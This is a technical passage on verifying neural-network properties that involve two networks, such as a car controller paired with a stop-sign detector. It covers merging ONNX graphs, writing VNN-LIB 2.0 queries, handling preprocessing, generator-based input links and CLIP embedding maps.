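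The controller f and the detector g start as separate files. An engineer can combine them into a *merged graph*, a single new ONNX file in which one input feeds both networks, or keep the files separate and declare each network in the query. Most existing work merges the networks because the standard query language did not allow several declared networks until version 2.0. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced that version in December 2025.

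### What VNN-LIB 1.0 can express

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query is a list of assertions about numbered variables, with X variables for the elements of the input and Y variables for the elements of the output. The language assumes one network with one input and one output, so a query cannot indicate which of two networks a given Y belongs to. Roy and colleagues add that version 1.0 has no number types and no precise syntax, and that solvers have come to accept incompatible dialects.

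Even the numbering of pixels is uncertain. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) allows two notations for images, one with an index for each dimension and an "unrolled" one with a single running number. It describes the unrolled order as row-major, numbering along each row in turn, but its formula numbers the pixels down each column. Counting from 0 in a 28 × 28 picture, the second pixel of the top row should be number 1, but the formula makes it number 28. Every number the formula produces still matches some pixel, so an engineer who followed it would transpose the picture without seeing an error.

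### Building the merged graph

According to ONNX's reference pages, the `merge_models` function in its Python library takes two models and a list of pairs, and connects the named outputs of one model to the named inputs of the other. This suits networks in a chain. In the stop-sign requirement, neither network reads the other's output, so the list would be empty and the merged model would keep two independent inputs. A solver could then assign different pictures to the detector and the controller. Giving both inputs the same name doesn't help because, according to its source code, the function rejects any name that occurs in both graphs outside a listed connection. A small extra model can solve this by copying the picture to two outputs, one for each network.

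The two files also have to agree in several respects before the merge:

- `merge_models` stops with an error if the files use different versions of the ONNX format or of its operator set. Under ONNX's versioning rules, any change to what an operator computes goes into a new operator set, so the same operator name can stand for different functions in two files. ONNX supplies a converter between operator-set versions. If only one file has to change, it should be g, because f is the network that will run in the car.
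- Names inside the two graphs must not clash. The function `add_prefix` puts a prefix such as `f_` or `g_` in front of every name in a model.
- Many networks expect a leading batch dimension, which counts the pictures processed together. For verification it should be fixed at 1. Where one network's output lacks that dimension, `expand_out_dim` adds it. Larger differences, such as a 28 × 28 picture for f and a flat list of 784 numbers for g, need a reshaping node.
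- Number types must match wherever tensors meet. If g uses 16-bit numbers and f uses 32-bit ones, the conversion nodes belong around g, so that f's arithmetic stays as deployed.

For the two-pixel example, with a batch dimension of 1, the procedure looks like this in pseudocode:

```
f = load("controller.onnx")
g = load("detector.onnx")
g = convert_version(g, operator_set_of(f))
f = add_prefix(f, "f_")
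g = add_prefix(g, "g_")

split = model with input x, shape [1, 2]
        to_f = Identity(x)
        to_g = Identity(x)

m = merge_models(split, f, [("to_f", "f_input")])
m = merge_models(m, g, [("to_g", "g_input")])

join = model with inputs a, shape [1, 2], and b, shape [1, 1]
       y = Concat(a, b, axis=1)

m = merge_models(m, join, [("f_output", "a"), ("g_output", "b")])
save(m, "combined.onnx")
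```

Someone who still has the training code can get the same graph by writing a wrapper module that runs both networks on its input and concatenates their outputs, then exporting that module.

The merged graph has one input with two elements and one output with three: brake, go and the detector's score, in that order. The assertions of a VNN-LIB 1.0 query on it are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
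(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_2 0.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The last two lines are the antecedent and the negated consequent. The input link doesn't appear, because the graph's wiring guarantees it.

`merge_models` ends by checking that the new file is valid ONNX, but this check can't detect outputs in the wrong order. If brake and go were swapped, the verifier would search for a picture in which the detector fires and go ≤ brake. It would then return unsat for a controller that never brakes, and the controller would appear to pass.

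### What else goes into the graph

Engineers also use the graph to encode parts of a property that the query language cannot express. Five benchmarks from the 2026 competition show how much of a property the graph can encode. Ladner and colleagues describe these benchmarks in their proposers' words.

The *cGAN* benchmark checks a generator that draws camera pictures of a vehicle ahead. The generator takes as input the distance at which the vehicle should appear and four noise values. As with stop signs, nobody can state this distance as a constraint on pixels, so the merged file feeds the picture into a discriminator network, which outputs a realism score and a predicted distance. The discriminator is effectively a specification network, though it reads the generator's output instead of sharing its input.

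The cGAN specification bounds the requested and predicted distances separately, the first to within r of a centre value and the second to within R of the same value, where R is slightly larger than r. The property still holds if the requested distance is at the low end of its interval and the prediction is at the high end of its own. It therefore guarantees only that the two distances differ by at most r + R, which is nearly twice the tolerance R.

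*LinearizeNN* avoids this looseness. It checks that the output y of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear model of the controller, that is, Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U for given bounds L and U. This condition relates the output to the input x, and the benchmark's designers say they could not state it directly in VNN-LIB. They added a skip connection, which carries the input values unchanged to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the equation for each local linear model. Part of the specification is therefore stored as weights in the model file, so changing the linear model requires a new file.

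An autoencoder g in the antecedent calls for the same technique, because its condition also compares outputs with inputs. Each pixel of g(x) must be within 0.1 of the same pixel of x. In a merged graph, a skip connection and a subtraction node can compute g(x) − x, so the query only has to constrain each element of the result to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

In *ml4acopf*, a network predicts how to run a power grid for a given load, and the property is that its predictions don't violate the physical constraints by more than a tolerance. The predicting network uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Another component in the same file computes how far each constraint is violated, using sigmoid, quadratic, sine and cosine functions. The designers put it there because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, and version 2.0 still supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The quadratic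 terms could move into a 2.0 query, but the sines and cosines would have to stay in the model.

*LSNC-ReLU* combines a controller for a small two-dimensional drone model with two other learned functions. One is a ReLU network that approximates the drone's dynamics, predicting the next state from the current state and the control signal. The other is a Lyapunov function V, which measures distance from the target state. If V falls at every step, the drone settles. Checking this requires computing V twice, before and after the step. Each specification restricts the states to a ring c1 < V(x) < c2, so its antecedent contains a condition on a learned function, as the stop-sign requirement does with "g fires". A proof applies to the learned dynamics and does not cover any difference between them and the real drone.

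*NN4Sys* contains networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, such as estimating how many rows a database query will return. Some of its properties require monotonicity: a larger input must give a larger output. A violation is a pair of inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network. Ladner and colleagues do not describe how the copies are built. However, the benchmark also comes in a VNN-LIB 1.0 version, which allows only one network with one input, so both copies must be in the same file and read different parts of one input vector.

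NN4Sys also describes a system that doesn't fit into one graph. A learned database index consists of several networks in a tree, where the output of one network selects which network runs next. Verifiers did not support this switch, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original index.

### Declaring each network in VNN-LIB 2.0

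A VNN-LIB 2.0 query consists of a version line, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. This is the running example in full:

```
(vnnlib-version 2,0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  Xf real [2])
  (declare-output Yf real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (declare-input  Xg real [2])
  (declare-output Yg real [1]))

; input region
(assert (>= Xf[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= Xf[0] 1.0))
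(assert (>= Xf[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= Xf[1] 1.0))

; input link: both networks see the same picture
(assert (== Xf[0] Xg[0]))
(assert (== Xf[1] Xg[1]))

; antecedent: the detector fires
(assert (>= Yg[0] 0.0))

; negated consequent: brake does not exceed go
(assert (<= Yf[0] Yf[1]))
```

The version line follows the grammar as Roy and colleagues print it. Their example of a real-valued query omits the line, so it is worth checking a new query with an official parser before giving it to a solver. According to Daggitt's announcement, parsers exist for C++, Python and Julia.

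A declaration describes only a network's interface, giving the shape and number type of each input and output. When starting the solver, the user specifies which ONNX file belongs to which declared name. The variable names don't have to match those in the file. If a network has several inputs or outputs, the solver matches them by order. A query can therefore still work after the model is re-exported, as long as the shapes and order stay the same.

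Networks cannot share an input variable, because the grammar requires every `declare-network` to contain at least one `declare-input` of its own and does not allow inputs to be declared anywhere else. A satisfying answer assigns a separate tensor to each declared input. In the example, only the two equality assertions ensure that f and g receive the same picture.

There is also no shorthand for equating whole pictures. Each reference to a variable must give one index per dimension, so `(== Xf Xg)` is legal only if both are single numbers. Equating a 28 × 28 picture across two networks takes 784 equalities, which can all go in one assertion with `and` but must each be written out. For k networks, the number is 784 × (k − 1). A 224 × 224 colour picture needs 150,528 equalities for two networks.

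A short loop can generate these links, even when the inputs have different shapes. If f takes a tensor of shape [1, 1, 28, 28] and g takes [1, 784], the loop links `Xf[0,0,i,j]` to `Xg[0,28*i+j]`, with each index written as a number, so neither model needs a reshaping node.

A missing equality, like a looser antecedent, can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. An equality between the wrong pixels is more dangerous because it can exclude a real counterexample.

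VNN-LIB 2.0 allows comparisons only between values of the same type and does not convert between types, so a query cannot link two networks by equating a 16-bit input with a 32-bit one. Declaring every tensor as `real` avoids this restriction, because a real-valued query ignores the element types in the model files. It also lets the solver treat the networks as exact functions on the real numbers, although they will run in floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues accept that the resulting answers can be unsound. They allow the type because many current solvers already work this way, and they want whoever writes the query to authorise it explicitly.

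Version 2.0 also makes some of the competition's constructions unnecessary. Assertions can combine inputs and outputs in one expression, so the autoencoder condition needs no skip connection and becomes `(<= (- Yg[0] Xg[0]) 0.1)` and its counterparts. A query can declare chained networks separately, like the generator and discriminator in cGAN, and link them with equalities between each output pixel of one and an input pixel of the other. A `declare-hidden` line lets the query refer to a tensor inside a network.

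### Several uses of one network

Some requirements use the same network twice, for example to compare the controller's response to a picture with its response to a darker version. The query then contains another declaration marked `equal-to`:

```
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  Xc real [2])
  (declare-output Yc real [2]))
```

The two declarations must have matching shapes and types, and the user must supply the same model file for both, not two files that compute the same function. A third use of f must refer to `f` rather than `f_copy`, because the standard forbids chains of references. Names can contain only letters, digits and underscores, so the name `f-copy` in one of Roy and colleagues' examples breaks their grammar.

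`isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure as another but different weights, such as a retrained controller or a *quantised* one, which stores its numbers with less precision. An engineer could use it to check whether the new controller brakes in every picture where the detector fires and the old controller brakes. The shapes must match, but the number types can differ. However, comparing the outputs of a 32-bit network with those of its 16-bit version requires the `real` type, because of the rule on comparisons. The verifier then takes the less precise weights into account but can ignore rounding during the computation.

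Both keywords are meant to let a solver reuse what it computes for one network when it analyzes the other. If both copies of f take images from the same region, for example, bounds on a neuron in one copy also hold for that neuron in the other, so the solver needs to compute them only once. Reuse is less direct for isomorphic networks, since different weights give different bounds. Roy and colleagues expect these hints to improve efficiency drastically but report no measurements.

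### What the tools produce

Several tools can generate queries from a more convenient description, and they differ in how they treat properties over several networks.

Demarchi and colleagues' CoCoNet is a graphical editor for networks and properties that saves the model as one `.onnx` file and the property as one `.smt2` file. The standard it was built for covered only sequential networks, in which each layer feeds the next, so a graph that splits into f and g is outside that standard's scope. DNNV is a framework in which users write properties in Python. The local robustness property on its *Examples* page uses a single network object, and Daggitt and colleagues classify DNNV's language as limited to one application of one network.

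CAISAR no longer fits the category they put it in. Alberti and colleagues give an example in which two networks read the same five-element input, with values between 0 and 1, and their first outputs must differ by at most 0.125. CAISAR loads both files and applies both networks to the same input vector in the specification. It then automatically edits the graphs to turn part of the specification into nodes in a new network. It can write the result as an ONNX file with a VNN-LIB property, or translate everything to SMT-LIB, the general language of SMT solvers. It supports nine verification tools this way without modifying them. Its internal format covers a subset of ONNX operator set 13, so newer models may need conversion first.

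Vehicle's compiler now produces VNN-LIB 2.0. For the stop-sign requirement, the user writes a single variable x and applies f and g to it. The compiler creates a separate input variable for each application, sets both equal to x, and then eliminates x, leaving the equalities between Xf and Xg. It also removes duplicate applications. In Daggitt and colleagues' worked example, a specification applies one network four times. The compiler infers from the equalities that two applications must give the same results as a third, so the final query declares only two networks. Removing duplicates matters when the detector is large, because a redundant copy would add all its ReLUs to the problem again.

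The query printed for that example declares the same network twice without `equal-to`, so a solver would not receive the hint that the two are copies. According to Vehicle's *Networks* page, each network is also limited to one input and one output node.

| Tool | Property over two networks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX `merge_models` | no property language | one merged ONNX file |
| CoCoNet | not supported | one ONNX file and one property file |
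| DNNV | not supported, according to Daggitt and colleagues | a query about one network |
| CAISAR | supported | an edited ONNX graph with a VNN-LIB property, or SMT-LIB |
| Vehicle | supported | a VNN-LIB 2.0 query with several declared networks |

### Choosing between the two

One of Roy and colleagues' two objections to merging is that it prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. This is a good reason to avoid merging in monotonicity and robustness queries, but it doesn't apply to the stop-sign requirement. The detector and the controller are different networks, preferably with different architectures, so neither `equal-to` nor `isomorphic-to` could be used and solvers would have no bounds to share.

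They also object that the verified file is no longer the file that runs in the deployed system. This objection applies to every merged query. A mistake in the merging script or in a version conversion can produce a proof about a network other than the deployed one. Declaring the networks separately reduces this risk but does not remove it. Under the current standard, a solver should report an error if the model files use different operator sets, so an engineer may still have to convert one of them. For the stop-sign requirement, the engineer can again convert g and leave the controller's file unchanged.

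The main argument for merging is practical, since most verifiers were built for one graph with one input. The 2.0 standard accommodates them by letting a tool report that it accepts only single-network queries. Merging also gives the solver one picture with 784 variables, instead of two pictures with 1,568 variables in total and 784 equalities between them. Methods that bound each input variable separately would lose those equalities, and with them the connection between the inputs of f and g.

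Verifiers can also do the merging themselves. Agate, an early-stage tool that entered the 2026 competition, combines a model and a VNN-LIB 2.0 specification into a single model that represents the whole satisfiability problem. The merging code is then part of the verifier, so every user tests it and projects don't need their own merging scripts.

A mixed form is possible too. Because version 2.0 allows several outputs, a query can declare one merged model with a single input and separate outputs for f and g. This needs no equalities and no concatenation, and it keeps the antecedent and consequent readable:

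```
(declare-network fg
  (declare-input  X  real [2])
  (declare-output Yf real [2])
  (declare-output Yg real [1]))
```

For a requirement like the stop-sign one, I expect it is safest to keep a 2.0 query with separate network declarations as the reference version and use a script to generate a merged graph from it for verifiers that need one. Reviewers can then read the property in one place, and a change to either network means rerunning the script instead of editing the merged graph by hand.

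## When the networks read different versions of the same input

So far both networks have read the same picture, so the input link has been one equality per pixel. But a detector from another supplier might take a large colour picture while the controller takes a small grey one, or the detector might read a different sensor. The link then has to describe which pairs of inputs can occur together, and its form depends on how the two inputs are related.

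| Relation between the inputs | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed linear calculation | greyscale, cropping, resizing | layers in front of each network |
| A calculation with limits or jumps | clipping, 8-bit storage | extra ReLUs, integer variables or a bounded error |
| A common cause, but no calculation from one to the other | camera and lidar, picture and physical state | generator networks that read the same state |
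| A learned relation between internal representations | a classifier and a vision-language model | a fitted affine map |

### Which errors in a link are safe

Suppose the detector in the two-pixel example takes p, the average of x1 and x2, as its input and computes g = ReLU(2p − 1) − 0.6. Since 2p = x1 + x2, this is the same detector as before, and it fires when p ≥ 0.8. If an engineer declares p as a separate input between 0 and 1 but omits the constraint 2p = x1 + x2, the solver can combine x = (0, 0) with p = 1. The detector's output is then 0.4, the margin is −1, and the solver returns sat. This counterexample is false because p should be 0 when both pixels are 0.

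If the query requires p to lie within a tolerance t of the average, the detector can fire wherever x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 − 2t. The margin is a concave function of the pixels, so it is smallest at a corner of this region.

| Tolerance t | Where the detector can fire | Smallest margin | Location | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 | 1.1 | (0.6, 1) | unsat |
| 0.1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4 | 0.9 | (0.4, 1) | unsat |
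| 0.2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 | 0.5 | (1, 0.2) | unsat |
| 0.3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | sat |
| no link | everywhere | −1 | (0, 0) | sat |

The property first fails at a tolerance of 0.3, with x = (1, 0) and p = 0.8. The detector's output is exactly 0 there, and brake and go both equal 1.

A tolerance is safe if the link admits every pair of inputs the deployed system can produce. Extra pairs can only add false counterexamples, and as with a looser antecedent, an unsat answer remains valid. If the link leaves out a pair that can occur, the solver never checks it and may return unsat despite a real violation.

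When p is exactly the average, a tolerance of 0.1 is therefore unnecessary but harmless, and the counterexample found with a tolerance of 0.3 cannot occur. But if the detector has its own camera, whose reading can differ from the average by up to 0.3, the pair x = (1, 0) and p = 0.8 can occur. A query with a tolerance of 0.1 excludes this pair and returns unsat. An engineer who is unsure how p relates to x should use a wider tolerance, although this will make some true properties impossible to prove.

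### Fixed preprocessing as layers

Most image preprocessing is linear. Normalisation subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. Greyscale conversion takes a weighted sum of red, green and blue, often with the weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. Cropping keeps only some of the pixels. Plain bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four old ones, with weights that depend on the two picture sizes and not on the pixel values.

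Each of these steps has the form Ax + b with a constant matrix A and a constant vector b, and so does any sequence of them. An engineer can therefore add the steps as layers in front of each network and feed both networks from one source picture. In the merging procedure of the previous section, only the small model that copies the picture changes:

```
split = model with input x, shape [1, 2]
        to_f = Identity(x)
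        to_g = MatMul(x, [[0.5], [0.5]])
```

If the query declares f and g separately, and `Xg` now has one element, the same link is a single assertion:

```
(assert (== (* 2.0 Xg[0]) (+ Xf[0] Xf[1])))
```

A tolerance of 0.1 on p takes two assertions instead:

```
(assert (<= (- (* 2.0 Xg[0]) (+ Xf[0] Xf[1])) 0.2))
(assert (<= (- (+ Xf[0] Xf[1]) (* 2.0 Xg[0])) 0.2))
```

A merged graph can represent the tolerance too. It needs a third input e, which the query restricts to [−0.1, 0.1], and a node that computes p = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + e.

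Layers have a practical advantage over equalities when the answer is sat. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition checked the inputs of every counterexample against the specification with no tolerance, because relaxing the input constraints can turn an unsat instance into a sat one. A floating-point solver may return a p that differs from the exact average in the last digit, and a strict checker would then reject a genuine counterexample. With a layer, the solver returns only x, and the checker computes p from it.

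The source should be the smallest picture from which both inputs can be computed. Suppose a camera delivers 256 × 256 grey pixels, g reads a 64 × 64 version and f reads a 32 × 32 version, and both versions are block averages. Each pixel of f's input is the average of four pixels of g's input, so g's input can serve as the source. This gives 4,096 source variables instead of 65,536. The query still covers the same pairs of inputs, because every 64 × 64 picture is the block average of some 256 × 256 picture.

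For the same reason, a query can usually omit preprocessing that both networks share. Xie and colleagues shrank traffic-sign pictures to 16 × 16 to keep verification tractable, and gave both networks the same small picture. Their query needs no resizing layer because it covers all 16 × 16 pictures, including every one that shrinking can produce. But the guarantee applies only to networks that run on pictures of that size.

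The encoded resizing should match the deployed code, because two programs that both offer "bilinear resizing" can use different weights. When a row of four pixels shrinks to two, a program that aligns the centres of the pixels averages the first two and the last two separately, while one that aligns the corner pixels returns the first and fourth and ignores those in between. ONNX's resizing operator has a setting for this alignment. Some image libraries also smooth a picture before shrinking it.

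In the running example, a program that aligns the left edges would give p = x1 instead of the average. If an engineer uses this convention in the query by mistake, the solver can return x = (0.8, 0) with a margin of −0.2. This is a false alarm, since the true average is 0.4 and the real detector does not fire. With a different controller, where brake = x1 and go = 0.7, the same mistake hides a failure. Under the wrong link, the detector fires only if x1 ≥ 0.8, so the controller always brakes when it fires and the solver returns unsat. But at (0.6, 1) the true average is 0.8, so the real detector fires and the car drives on.

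Applying a preprocessing step twice can be even worse. If the pixels already lie between 0 and 1 and the graph divides them by 255 again, p never exceeds 1/255. The detector then cannot fire, so the query is unsat for every controller, including one that never brakes.

**Steps that depend on the picture.** It is not always obvious whether a preprocessing step is linear. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical preprocessing sequence for an aircraft camera. The sequence crops each picture, converts it to grey, reduces it to 8 × 16 pixels in a way that brightens the runway markings, and shifts the brightness so that the pixels average 0.5.

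The brightness shift subtracts the picture's mean from each pixel and adds 0.5. The mean varies from picture to picture, but it is a linear function of the pixels, so the shift is linear apart from the constant. Dividing by the picture's own standard deviation would not be linear. The size reduction is probably not linear, because a plain average would blend thin markings with the darker ground around them. If it took the brightest pixel of each block, for example, ReLUs could still compute it exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

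If another network chooses the crop position, the crop is not linear, because the pixels it selects depend on the input. If there are only a few possible positions, the engineer can write one query for each, with the crop fixed at that position and a condition that the other network chooses it.

### Clipping, rounding and 8-bit values

Clipping limits a value to a range, for instance after a change in brightness. Two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

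clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

This gives 0 when z is negative, z when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Clipping makes verification harder only for pixels whose value can cross 0 or 1. For other pixels, both ReLUs are stable, so the verifier can treat them as linear.

Rounding is harder because it jumps. A camera file usually stores each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, so a brightness v becomes q = round(255·v)/255. As in the road example, no ReLU network can make such a jump, but a mixed-integer program can. It needs an integer variable k between 0 and 255 for each pixel, with

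−0.5 ≤ 255·v − k ≤ 0.5 and q = k/255.

When v lies exactly halfway between two levels, these constraints allow either one. The link therefore allows slightly more than the real rounding step does, which is safe.

A verifier without integer variables can still restrict inputs to discrete values if the network has an output that violates the specification for any value in between. The *SAT ReLU* benchmark in the 2026 competition does this to turn Boolean formulas into verification problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, each input can vary between 0 and 1, but any value other than 0 or 1 makes a second output positive, and the specification requires that output to be at most 0. For a single input x, the function x − ReLU(2x − 1) behaves this way, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them.

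An 8-bit pixel needs eight such inputs, one for each bit. A 28 × 28 picture would need 6,272 of them, each with an unstable ReLU, so an exact encoding of this kind is realistic only for very small inputs.

Alternatively, the engineer can replace the rounding step with a bounded error. Rounding to 8 bits changes a value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, so the engineer can write q = v + e and let e take any value between −1/510 and 1/510. In the running example, storing p as an 8-bit number gives a tolerance of 1/510, which lowers the smallest margin from 1.1 to about 1.096. The property still holds, so an exact encoding would bring no benefit.

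Later steps can enlarge the error. For a linear step, the error bound on each output is the sum of the input error bounds, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Averaging and greyscale conversion have positive weights that sum to 1, so they do not increase the bound. A normalisation that divides by 0.25 makes the bound four times as large, about 0.008.

Where the rounding happens matters more than how coarse it is. If the camera rounds the picture before it reaches either network, both networks read the same rounded values and the link needs no error term. The query can let the shared pixels vary continuously, since that range includes all 256 levels. The link needs an error term only if rounding happens on one branch, such as when the resized picture that g reads is stored in 8 bits. If the solver returns a counterexample with pixels between two levels, the engineer can round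 them and rerun the networks to see whether the violation remains.

### A common source for a picture and a physical state

Neither a camera picture nor a lidar scan determines the other. The same applies to a picture and a physical quantity such as the distance to the car ahead, because the camera can record different cars in different weather at the same distance. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of real pictures a system might encounter.

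Both inputs come from the same scene, though. An engineer can represent the scene with a few state variables s, such as position and heading, and a few *latent* variables z for everything else that affects the picture. A generator network G then turns s and z into a picture, and f reads G(s, z). The antecedent can refer to s directly, or to a network that reads s.

The two-pixel example has a simple exact generator. Let s be the average brightness and z half the difference between the pixels, so that G(s, z) = (s + z, s − z). If z can range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the query keeps both pixels between 0 and 1, G can produce every picture. The requirement "if s ≥ 0.8, then brake > go" is then equivalent to the original one, and its smallest margin is 1.1, at s = 0.8 and z = −0.2.

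If z is restricted to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, the smallest margin rises to 1.15. It rises only because the generator can no longer produce the hardest picture, (0.6, 1), not because the controller has improved.

Katz and colleagues applied this construction to a Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The controller network reads 128 greyscale pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading deviates from the runway's. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The main safety property is that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line.

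They trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. A generator learns to produce pictures for a given state, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from the training pictures. The generator's inputs were the two state variables and two latent variables meant to capture differences such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

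The first generator used an architecture that most verifiers could not process, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. They joined this smaller generator to the controller, which gave a network with 4 inputs instead of 128.

To follow the aircraft over time, they divided the states into 16,384 rectangular cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell. They used these angles to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. It settles near the centre within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction.

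Katz and colleagues state that these guarantees apply only to pictures the generator can produce. They therefore measured how well the generator covers the training pictures, using a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each one. The distance is Euclidean, and a distance of 1 corresponds to changing a single pixel from white to black.

The measurement exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator trained directly against the discriminator. It mainly produced pictures from between the dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would not have covered the moments when a dash is in view, and the verifier's output would not have revealed the gap.

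Even the better generator often produced pictures with visible defects when a latent variable was near −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes unrealistic pictures, and with them some false counterexamples, but it can also remove realistic pictures, as in the two-pixel example. They report that the cut did not significantly worsen the distances to the training pictures, which is reassuring for this runway but does not prove that the generator covers every real picture. The training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch in a simulator, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

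An engineer can widen such a link by adding a bounded error to each generated pixel. If every training picture lies within a Euclidean distance r of a generated one for the same state, allowing an error of up to r per pixel makes the query cover all the training pictures. This adds 128 input variables for the taxiing network, and the property may no longer be provable if r is large.

Another weakness of the cell method is that it doesn't keep each state linked to its own steering angle. For each cell, it combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, although the aircraft may never have both at once. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this by adding the equations of motion to the generator and controller, so that one network maps the current state to the next. They also join several time steps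 into one larger network, which reduces the errors that build up when the method rounds the reachable states to whole cells after each step.

On the taxiing problem, the older method converges to a reachable region 175% larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system with 24 times as many image values, for which the older method could not prove any state safe. Their formulation lets the latent variables change freely between time steps, so the weather could in principle switch from one moment to the next. The link therefore covers more cases than occur in reality, and any safety proof still holds.

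The approach remains in use. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the 2026 competition contains the taxiing network, and the cGAN benchmark has generators for pictures of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Another benchmark, on real-world distribution shifts, uses a generator that takes a fixed picture of a digit and latent values describing a distortion, and produces a slanted version of the digit. The original picture is the common source, and the classifier has to recognise every version the generator can produce from a ball of latent values.

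**Two sensors.** For a controller that reads a camera and a detector that reads lidar, the query needs one generator for each sensor:

```
picture = G_camera(s, z_camera)      f reads picture
scan    = G_lidar(s, z_lidar)        g reads scan
```

Both generators must receive the same s, or the solver could place the stop sign 5 metres ahead for one sensor and 50 metres ahead for the other. The latent variables can be separate or shared. If they are separate, the solver can combine a foggy picture with a scan from a clear day, which may cause false counterexamples but cannot hide a violation that the two generators can represent. Sharing a variable for fog removes those counterexamples, but it is safe only if fog affects both sensors in the way the generators have learned.

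**Known geometry.** When the engineer has an accurate model of the scene, a learned generator may be unnecessary. The MetaRoom benchmark projects a dense cloud of measured points into a camera and moves the camera slightly along or around an axis. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and gives the verifier these intervals. Because the intervals allow every combination of pixel values, the link includes far more pictures than the camera can produce, which form only a thin curve when it moves along a line. This may be one reason the movements are so small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

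### Linking networks through learned embeddings

Some specification networks are too large to include in a query. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, is attractive as g because it lets an engineer write requirements in ordinary words. It scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a photo of a metallic object" by converting both into vectors, called embeddings, and computing their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

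Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, did this for a ResNet18 image classifier with ten classes. One requirement is that if f outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" matches the image better than "ears" does. They represent each concept by the average embedding of several captions that describe it.

Verifying this directly would mean putting CLIP's image encoder and the whole of f into one query. Instead, Mangal and colleagues split f into an encoder, which turns the picture into a vector w of 512 numbers, and a head, which turns w into class scores. They then predict CLIP's embedding of the picture from w with an affine map:

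z = Mw + d

The matrix M and the vector d come from a least-squares fit. They minimise the average squared distance, over the training pictures, between Mw + d and CLIP's embedding of the same picture.

With this map, both sides of the requirement depend on the picture only through w. Mangal and colleagues prove that checking f over a set of pictures is then equivalent to checking the head over the corresponding set of vectors w. In their classifier the head is a single linear layer, so the counterexample query has only linear constraints:

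- w lies in a given box.
- The score for "truck" is at least as high as every other class score.
- z = Mw + d.
- z matches "ears" better than "wheels".

The last condition is linear because both cosines divide by the length of z, which cancels. A threshold on one cosine, such as "the match with 'wheels' is at least 0.25", would not simplify this way. Each query took at most a few seconds.

On test pictures, the map had a mean squared error of 0.963, which is hard to interpret without the scale of the embeddings. Its R² was 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Mangal and colleagues regard this as good alignment, and it may be for comparing broad concepts. But an equality that misses about a fifth of the variation is risky as an input link.

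In the paper's example of this problem, a test picture shows a plane, which CLIP recognises but f calls a ship. Applying CLIP's classifier to the embedding computed from f's own vector w also gives "ship", because the map has carried f's mistake into the specification.

This matters because a specification network is useful only if it can disagree with f. The picture violates the requirement "if CLIP recognises a plane, f outputs 'plane'". But when the fitted map replaces CLIP's encoder, the antecedent becomes false and the violation disappears from the query.

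A later study suggests that this is common. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of map to find which part of a classifier causes its errors. For images that f misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly, they compared the classes that CLIP's classifier assigns to the mapped embedding and to CLIP's own embedding. They attributed the error to f's encoder if the two classes differed and to f's head if they matched.

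They attribute about 40% of ordinary misclassifications and 90% of successful adversarial attacks to the encoder. This diagnosis depends on the map being of high quality. In all these cases the mapped embedding gives the wrong class, whether the encoder or the map is at fault. A combined query for "if CLIP recognises class c, f outputs c" would therefore miss about 40% of the ordinary violations in their data and 90% of the adversarial ones.

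Mangal and colleagues partly answer this objection. They use the mapped scores to study which concepts f's representation contains, and they check on test pictures that the scores behave sensibly. For that purpose, CLIP only has to help interpret f's representation, so it doesn't need to be an independent check on f. The proofs should then be read as statements about f's internal representation, not about what is in the picture.

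An engineer who does want a second opinion can add a tolerance, as with p. To compare "wheels" with "ears", the tolerance only has to cover the error in the difference between their two scores, which is a single number for each picture, rather than the errors in all 512 coordinates. The largest error in that difference on held-out pictures is a starting point, though other pictures may exceed it.

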